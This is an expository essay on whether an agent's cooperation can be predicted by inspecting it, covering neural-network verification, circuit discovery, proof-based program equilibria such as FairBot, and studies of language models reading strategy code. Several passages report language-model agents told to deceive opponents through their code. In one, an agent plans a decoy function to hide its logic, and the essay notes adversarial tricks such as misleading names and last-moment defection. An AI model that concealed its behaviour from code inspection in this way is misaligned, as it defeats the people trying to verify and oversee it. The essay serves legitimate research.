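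The counting question is probably the most relevant to Newcomb's problem, because its answer gives the probability of cooperation when the predictor knows only part of the situation (assuming the unknown facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false). An exact count is intractable even for linear models, but a predictor that needs only 50.05% accuracy can use an estimate instead. Filling in the unknown facts at random 10,000 times and running the model on each result estimates the probability to within about one percentage point, without access to the weights.

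A guarantee requires inspection, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier to obtain one. In its example, a network given the inputs 0, 1 and 1 produces a score of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, interval bounds put the class 1 score between 15 and 22 and the class 2 score between 46 and 55. The two fixed inputs therefore guarantee class 2, and together they form an explanation of the prediction. To get a smaller explanation, the method tries to free each remaining input in turn, which takes one verification per input.

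That is slow for images, so Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike and verify the resulting smaller network. They build it so that any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When a check fails, they enlarge the network and try again. Faster methods that rely on sampling mostly gave explanations that weren't sufficient.

All of these guarantees also cover inputs that would never occur in practice, which an inspector may not care about. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a detector that separates realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, and requires explanations to hold only on the realistic ones. The difficulty of finding an explanation then depends on the detector. For a decision tree that tells handwritten zeros from ones, a fast algorithm can find a set of pixels that guarantees the answer and from which no pixel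 can be dropped. If the detector is a neural network, the same task is NP-hard.

The task stays easy if the detector is also a decision tree, because the two trees can be combined into one. Amir and colleagues prove that neural networks can be combined with their detectors in the same way, but that linear models can't (assuming P and NP differ). An agent that reads ordinary text would need a detector for realistic text, which would presumably have to be a large neural network.

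### Finding the circuit responsible

Another approach is to look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that reproduces its behaviour on some task while the other components stay at fixed values. An inspector could then study only the circuit. Deciding whether there is a circuit of at most k components that matches the network on every input has the same form as deciding whether there is a small set of facts that guarantees a choice, so the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Trying every possible circuit is impractical because the number of circuits doubles with each component added to the network.

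Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham identified an easier goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which matches the network and contains at least one component whose removal would break the match. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes how to find one by binary search. The search starts with the full network, which matches, and the empty circuit, which doesn't, and repeatedly halves the gap until the matching and non-matching circuits differ by one component. For 1,000 components, this takes about ten checks. Finding a circuit in which every component is necessary can take up to a million checks, because the method may have to go through the components again after each removal.

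Even then, the result may not be the smallest circuit or the only one. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components output 1.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x2 | x1 | x1 | x1 XOR x2 | x1 XOR x2 | 0 |

XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Most of the components cancel out, and the network as a whole outputs x2. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a circuit from which no single component can be removed, although 2 and 3 can be removed together. Component 1 reproduces the network's output by itself, and so do components 2 and 4 as a pair. These last two circuits share no components, so an inspector who found one of them would predict the network's output perfectly but could still be wrong about how it works.

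Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing it with the network on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues tested this method against a verifier that proves the circuit matches the network on every input in a small neighbourhood of the samples. They ran both methods on 100 batches from each of four image datasets.

| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Verifier: time |
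|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s |

All of the verified circuits matched the full network, because the method removes a component only if it can prove that the circuit will still match. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones (19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10). This is one of the clearer cases of inspection doing better than watching outputs, but verification took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling, and the networks were small.

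### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe is the best available measure of what verifiers can do. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

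The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloped bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

One entrant, SobolBox, is a black-box tool. It searches for violations and estimates the range of the network's outputs. If it finds no violation and the estimated range doesn't allow one, it reports that the property holds. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, it found 42 of the 47 violations, and all 115 of its reports that a property held were correct. So careful testing can give the right answer in most cases when a network has only five inputs. But those 115 reports were well-founded guesses rather than proofs, and on a set of image-generating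 networks two of SobolBox's 21 answers were wrong.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. A proof's reliability depends on the program that produced it, and the organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of weights. The image-generating networks have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and the two best tools solved 20 of the 21 tasks. On a set of image classifiers chosen partly for their difficulty, the best result was 38 out of 60. Their developers had trained these classifiers to be easier to verify, giving up some accuracy. One of them labels 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the images that tiny changes to the pixels wouldn't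 change the correct label. For another 7%, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

Many of the competition's properties require the network's answer to stay the same when an input changes very slightly. These are modest predictions, because someone has already run the network on an almost identical input. The ACAS Xu properties are more informative because they cover large regions of possible encounters.

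### Transformers and language models

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. The competition also includes two image classifiers that, like language models, are transformers. These have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, simplified their design to make verification feasible.

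The tasks closest to language involve classifying sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights then labels it. The verifier tries to prove that the label is the same everywhere in a box that contains the numbers for the original sentence and a set of paraphrases. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a paraphrase left out of the set may fall outside the box.

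Understanding how a network works can make proofs about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on a one-layer transformer that reads K numbers and should output the largest. The goal is to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. The obvious proof is to run the model on every input. If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, this takes about 17 million runs, and each number added to the input multiplies the total by 64.

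Now suppose the inspector works out that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. In simplified form, the proof then has to show from the weights that each number attracts sufficiently more attention than any smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. In the experiments, proofs that used more understanding of the model needed less computation, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy.

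But real weights follow such a description only approximately, and the proof has to allow for whatever the description leaves out. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are random, they will mostly cancel and add up to less than 0.1, but a proof must assume the worst case, a total of 1. *Compact Proofs* identifies the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle, and suggests settling for guarantees about the typical case. The researchers also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about copying. Their model had only attention layers, without the other kinds of layer that language models contain.

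Language models are much larger than any of these networks. The largest open-weight models have had about a trillion weights since 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 has and 75 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network has.

Network size is one difficulty in verification, and stating the property precisely is another. The rule that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead can be written as a few inequalities about five inputs and five scores. "Never defects" could also be written as an inequality if the model had to answer with a single token. But the proof would also need an exact description of every prompt that presents a Prisoner's Dilemma, which no short list of inequalities can provide.

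## Programs that read each other's source code in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The property to prove is far easier to state for a short program that plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma, since it is just that this program cooperates with that one. Game theorists study such cases as program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its opponent gets 0.

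*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases the game on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, just as mutual defection is in the ordinary game. But the program game also has equilibria in which both players cooperate.

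### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program just compares two texts:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if the text of other is identical to my own text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits this program to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), and notes that Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later used it. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

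If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects, so that player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

CliqueBot can predict what an exact copy of itself will do without analysing any code, but any edit to the copy ends their cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a copy with one added comment. The comment doesn't change how the program works, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. The same happens if one player writes CliqueBot in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

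### The folk theorem

Comparing texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In game theory, a "folk theorem" shows that many payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's version uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player facing a defector can always defect too. Under the theorem, program equilibria for any number of players can produce exactly those payoffs that give every player at least their threat point and that some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, would produce.

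Suppose the plan is that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Both players submit the same text, which contains both players' parts and a punishment for each. If the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player changes the text, the other's program defects, and the player who made the change gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing the text, so this unequal plan is an equilibrium, as equal cooperation is.

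Reading each other's code makes cooperation a possible stable outcome, but not the only one. The players also have to agree beforehand on one exact program text, which itself takes considerable coordination.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar opponent. Their FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev had described in an unpublished draft, looks for a proof:

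```
FairBot(other):
    if there is a proof that other cooperates with FairBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any program as a number, so they can use arithmetic to make statements about what programs do. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

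Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove "if it's provable, it's true" only about statements that it can prove anyway. This is strange, because the claim seems like something a good proof system should accept about every statement.

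Suppose two FairBots, perhaps written in different languages, play each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. From the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, because it follows from the code.
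4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs avoid an endless chain of "I cooperate if you cooperate if I cooperate". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the proof for this case using a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable, and combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs would act on that proof by cooperating. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument therefore proves Ψ, and so both programs cooperate.

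Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot doesn't depend on how its opponent is written. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets a payoff of 3 against CooperateBot, although it could safely get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, even though sparing such a trusting opponent might seem decent. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "could" mutate and make its host much sicker but won't, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends.

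Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left, assuming unlimited proof searches.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
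|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A proof-based program needs something like the test against DefectBot to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. If the program's choice depends only on how its opponent acts toward it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with it, so the program has no basis for distinguishing the two and has to cooperate with both.

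The second test also needs a stronger proof system. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so PrudentBot runs this test with the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom.

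PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, and no program is. Somebody could always submit an opponent that cooperates with everyone except PrudentBot.

### Limiting the search

FairBot and PrudentBot as described so far can't be run as programs, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Against DefectBot, for example, an unlimited search would never end. Critch solved this for FairBot by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. There are finitely many of these, so the program always halts. Critch then proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. They cooperate even if their source code and limits differ, as long as both limits are high enough.

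This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the limited FairBot is a checker that may leave some cases undecided, and it defects in those cases. Its predictions of cooperation are always right, but it fails to identify some opponents that would have cooperated.

One possible opponent works out what FairBot will do and then does the opposite. If FairBot found a proof that this opponent cooperates, FairBot would cooperate and the opponent would defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects, and the opponent cooperates. FairBot has failed to predict its opponent's move, but it gets a payoff of 5 and the opponent gets 0.

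The length limit must be high enough to fit the relevant proof. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects, while a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, should be more than enough. Their programs try every string in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters. A better search could be much faster, and programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that two FairBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

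Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, still describe the search as impractical to run. They worked out what the programs do by proving theorems about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation, which is about 159,000 lines long. More than half of it proves that the proof system can check its own proofs without making them too much longer, a fact that Critch had assumed in a stronger form.

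A limited PrudentBot is harder to analyse. To cooperate with a FairBot that has limit k, it must prove within k characters that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that this isn't always possible. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, which would make the proof false, so the search fails and the program defects. Any proof of at most k characters that the search fails would lead to a proof that the program defects. If this second proof also fitted within the limit, the search would have found it.

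They constructed a limited PrudentBot and proved that it defects against CooperateBot when k is large. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself depends on a question about proof lengths that was still open in November 2026. The 3s in PrudentBot's row of the table therefore remain unproven for programs that could run.

### Visible code and wrong predictions

Even people who can see a program's full code often mispredict what it will do in this game. Critch and colleagues described the limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly guessed that two copies would defect. Critch had earlier put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them, including Critch, got it right at first.

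A second program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. Two CUPODs with a high limit on proof length both defect, although many people expect CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that there is such a proof. If the limit is too low for that proof, they both cooperate, so inspecting each other more thoroughly leaves both players worse off.

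Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect against CUPOD and CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it with a symmetry argument. They designed their proof system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns FairBot into CUPOD and vice versa, so the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

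They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which was written by three experts on this kind of reasoning. The mistake concerns DIMCID, a program of a few lines that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The paper's answer to an exercise marked "easy" was that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate. But a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove that conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against everyone once the limit is high enough.

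Twelve programs can be paired in 78 ways, including each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of these pairings for large k. The other nine depend on the open question about proof lengths, so nobody knows how to predict them, even though the source code contains all the information needed.

### Running the opponent instead

A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that do this could simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

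When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Eventually one of them cooperates without running a simulation. Each program before it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 5 in a tenth of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.4, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

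The simulating program doesn't need to prove anything, so it works even against code that is hard to interpret. Oesterheld later showed that it achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and with a version of PrudentBot that allows for occasional random cooperation. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

Simulation is harder with three players because each program has two others to simulate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is nearly two when ε is small, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. The paper shows how simulation can support many more equilibria, but also proves that it can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

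### What the model assumes

Each program receives the exact code of the other. Barasz and colleagues list this perfectly reliable exchange among the artificial features of their setup. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only stable outcome (leaving aside random choices between programs) is mutual defection, as in the ordinary game. Black-box testing can leave players in this position, because a program can pass every test and still defect in the real game.

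The code the opponent reads must be the code that runs. A player who shows FairBot to the opponent but runs DefectBot gets 5. Tennenholtz's version prevents this by running both programs on a shared computer. Critch considers two FairBots on separate computers and asks whether one could gain by printing "defect" at the last moment, after the other has found its proof. It can't, because a program that would do this isn't FairBot, and the other would have found no proof that it cooperates. This assumes that nobody can alter the program after the inspection.

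Proof-based programs also need a language in which proofs about code are feasible. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program halts. Critch and colleagues allow any programming language, but the proof system must be able to describe programs, its own proofs and their lengths. They conjecture that other reasoners with similar abilities, including ones that use machine learning, might behave the same way, but their theorems don't cover this.

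The programs in these examples are a few lines long, and the rule each one follows is plain from its code. FairBot cooperates only when it can verify, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. This gives players a reason to write clearly. Researchers have also studied versions of the game in which neural networks replace these programs, but a network's weights are not written to be readable.

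## Language models that predict strategies from Python source

FairBot needs a formal proof before it cooperates, and searching for one is impractical. A person reading a short program can usually work out what it will do without a formal proof, but this was hard to automate. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly. Language models can now read code, which makes an informal version of FairBot's check possible.

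### The SPARC benchmark

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models predict a strategy's behavior from its source code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, an open-source Python library. Each strategy is a program that looks at the moves so far and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). The programs average 76 lines and range from 23 to 278. A model reads the source and predicts, yes or no, whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

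A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so each program comes in three versions. The first is the original. The second, "masked", has no comments and a meaningless class name. In the third, "obfuscated", a tool has also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings.

Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. With scrambled names, a simple version might look like this:

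```
def qz(vk, wp):
    if not wp:
        return "C"
    if wp[-1] == "D":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Here vk lists the strategy's own past moves and wp lists the opponent's. The program plays against a pure cooperator as follows.

1. In round 1, wp is empty, so the program returns C.
2. In round 2, wp contains a single C. Its last entry isn't D, so the program reaches the final line and returns C.
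3. The program returns D only if the last entry in wp is D. A pure cooperator never adds a D, so the program cooperates in every later round too.

The answer is yes, and a reader can find it without recognising tit-for-tat. But a reader who thinks that wp lists the strategy's own moves will also answer yes, because a program that starts with C and repeats its own moves always cooperates. Against a defector, tit-for-tat defects from round 2, while the misread program would keep cooperating. A reader can therefore give a correct answer in SPARC while seriously misunderstanding the program.

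### Accuracy and the base rate

The table gives results for some of the models. Where a model has two figures, the first is for an immediate answer and the second is for an answer after step-by-step reasoning. By default, the last two models reason before answering.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4%, 75.1% | 58.1%, 75.1% | 43.6%, 65.6% |
| Mistral Small | 40.2%, 79.7% | 47.3%, 80.1% | 41.5%, 73.9% |
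| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7%, 86.3% | 77.2%, 87.6% | 72.2%, 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1%, 86.7% | 75.9%, 85.9% | 77.2%, 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped every model that didn't already reason by default, and nearly doubled Mistral Small's score on the original programs. Some of this reasoning is close to simulation, since a model that works through ten rounds in writing is running the program by hand. Scrambling the names lowered o4-mini's score by about four percentage points, or roughly nine programs, so o4-mini can't have relied mainly on names. The smallest Qwen model's score fell by almost ten points even with reasoning.

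Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report what share of the strategies cooperate in all ten rounds, so we don't know how accurate a predictor would be if it always gave the more common answer. Its accuracy must be at least 50%, because there are only two answers. If it is 60%, the predictor is wrong on 40% of the programs, and o4-mini, which is wrong on about 12%, makes 70% fewer errors. If it is 80%, o4-mini makes only 40% fewer. Mistral Small's accuracy of 40.2% would fit a figure of about 60% if the model had given the rarer answer every time, but that is a guess.

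The library's tournaments don't give the right base rate. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cooperation rate of 61.9% when the library's strategies play each other, but that figure counts single moves against all kinds of opponents. Tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperates with a cooperator but lowers the average by punishing defectors.

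An overall accuracy of 88% would probably be more than enough for Newcomb's problem. If 60% of the strategies cooperate, the share of cooperators predicted correctly and the share of the others predicted correctly add up to at least 1.7, while one-boxing requires a sum of only 1.001.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But even a perfect prediction from the source would only match the result of running the program, and running ten rounds takes far less computing than asking a language model. In such a short game, a tester could also learn a deterministic strategy's complete policy by running it on every possible history of its opponent's moves. Over ten rounds, there are only 1,023 of these histories (1 before the first round, 2 before the second, 4 before the third and so on).

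In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly had three models write 9,216 strategies for games with larger groups, and ran each one on all 5,461 possible histories in a four-player, seven-round game. Reading the code becomes more valuable when there are too many inputs to try, as when a strategy's input includes the opponent's source code.

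### Strategies that use random numbers

Of the 239 strategies, 85 use random numbers, and the models were significantly less accurate on these. Misreading the code may be only part of the reason, because even a correct reading can't determine random moves. For example, a strategy that defects at random in 5% of rounds cooperates ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Asking the models for a probability would be a fairer test on such programs.

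However, some random strategies are completely predictable in this test. Champion, an entry in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's second tournament, draws a random number to decide whether to punish a defection. It always cooperates with a pure cooperator, which never defects. To predict this from the code, a reader has to notice that the random number has no effect against such an opponent.

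Champion also shows that predicting a program's behaviour may require knowing how it will be run as well as reading its source code. Knight and colleagues found that the original Fortran program never sets its count of the opponent's cooperative moves to zero. Depending on the compiler and how the organiser runs the matches, the count may carry over from an earlier match and make the new opponent look more cooperative than it is.

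### Programs that language models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages. At every stage, two copies of the language model Kimi K2 each saw the history of the contest and their opponent's previous program. Each copy wrote a plan in English and then turned it into Python. The two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each could read the other's current source code while playing.

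There were three types of agent. Payoff maximisers were told only to get the highest score. Cooperative maximisers were told to do this as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive maximisers could mislead the opponent through their code's logic or presentation.

The same types also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid. A player gains a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten contests for each pairing in each game.

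All three types of agent generally did best against a cooperative agent, which the plain maximisers and deceptive agents exploited only moderately. Plain maximisers were the strongest in the Coin Game, but results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on which types were paired. The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less in later stages, when the models had already seen the opponent's earlier program and could adapt their own before play began. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and don't need to read its code.

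Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modelled a population in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. Plain maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

In a separate test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The programs were written independently, unlike the exact copies CliqueBot requires for cooperation, and they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. It isn't clear how much of this came from comparing code, because the instructions suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, and two tit-for-tat players would cooperate without reading each other's code.

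### Instructions to deceive

GPT-4o judged whether each program attempted to exploit the opponent, defend against it, copy it or mislead it. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they used misleading code with any frequency. But GPT-4o also saw the agents' private plans, in which deceptive agents had been told to describe their tricks, so its judgments partly reflect what the agents intended. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how often agents fooled their opponents.

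In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent worked out from its opponent's previous program that the opponent followed a fixed, greedy rule. The agent planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the move with the best result. To hide this, its program would contain a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move" and a comment describing the method as a slightly improved greedy rule.

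The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comment (the instructions for writing the code forbade comments). The simulation is in a short loop at the end, and anyone who traces that loop can see what it does. The program also appears to swap the two coin colours when it predicts the opponent's move, so its predictions would often be wrong. Someone who had read only the plan would have expected the simulation to be hidden and accurate.

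### Source code compared with observed behaviour

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) compare inspection and black-box testing more directly in *RevengeBench*. They asked twelve language models to reconstruct hidden programs by watching them play. The 75 target programs played five games, including poker, and were 29 to 443 lines long. The models could also write opponents to provoke revealing behaviour. Their reconstructions averaged between 34% and 72% on a scale where 0% is a simple starter program and 100% is a program that always makes the target's moves.

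Rahmani and colleagues then had five models write programs to beat 20 of the targets. Each model worked under three conditions: with only the rules of the game, with a reconstruction of the target, and with the target's true source code. Every model won most often with the true source and least often with only the rules. Weaker models gained the most from the extra information, while stronger ones found good strategies by playing repeatedly.

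Reconstructing the code from behaviour helped the models, but having the source code helped them more. The experiment measured wins rather than predictions, and it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from reading the code, because a model that has the source code can also run it.

### Strategies written in prose

A strategy can also be a paragraph of English. In a game Glass designed, one player sees another's written strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money equally with them or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and determined whether the first player split the money or kept it.

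One strategy, "Chivalry", treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. The model's decisions for Chivalry against all nine strategies in the tournament were consistent with its decisions for the other players. Another strategy, "Mirror", shares only with players who would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and keeping are both consistent with the text, and the model chose sharing. Two FairBots cooperate through Löb's theorem, but cooperation between two Mirrors depends on the model's judgement.

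Accuracy has little meaning in this game because the model's interpretation of a strategy determines what the strategy does. Players still have a strong reason to write their strategies clearly. With the payoffs Glass used, a player gains about as much from receiving one share as it loses by giving five, so a cooperative player loses a lot if the model misclassifies it as selfish.

### Long and adversarial code

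SPARC's longest program has 278 lines, while large software projects can have millions. Its strategies also don't read the opponent's source code, so predicting them doesn't involve the circular reasoning that led experts to mispredict FairBot.

Scrambled names are a mild form of obfuscation. In SPARC, a name is either accurate or meaningless, but an adversary could name a defecting strategy "AlwaysCooperate" and add comments to match. An adversary could also exploit the ten-round test with a program that first defects in round 11. That program counts as cooperative, and a reader asked only about the first ten rounds has no reason to mention the later defection. A more determined adversary could make the program's choice depend on a calculation that no reader can finish.

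### Code that calls a neural network

Some strategies in the Axelrod library use a small neural network to choose their moves. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.ann* computes a list of facts about the game so far, such as whether the opponent cooperated in the first round, and passes them to the network. A function called "load_weights" gets the network's weights from a separate source. With ten facts and five hidden units, the network would have 60 weights, and the code would be the same whatever their values.

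This file shows that the network can respond only to the listed facts, so two histories that agree on all of them must lead to the same move. A reader can't tell from the file what that move is, even against a pure cooperator, but someone with the weights can find out by running the program.

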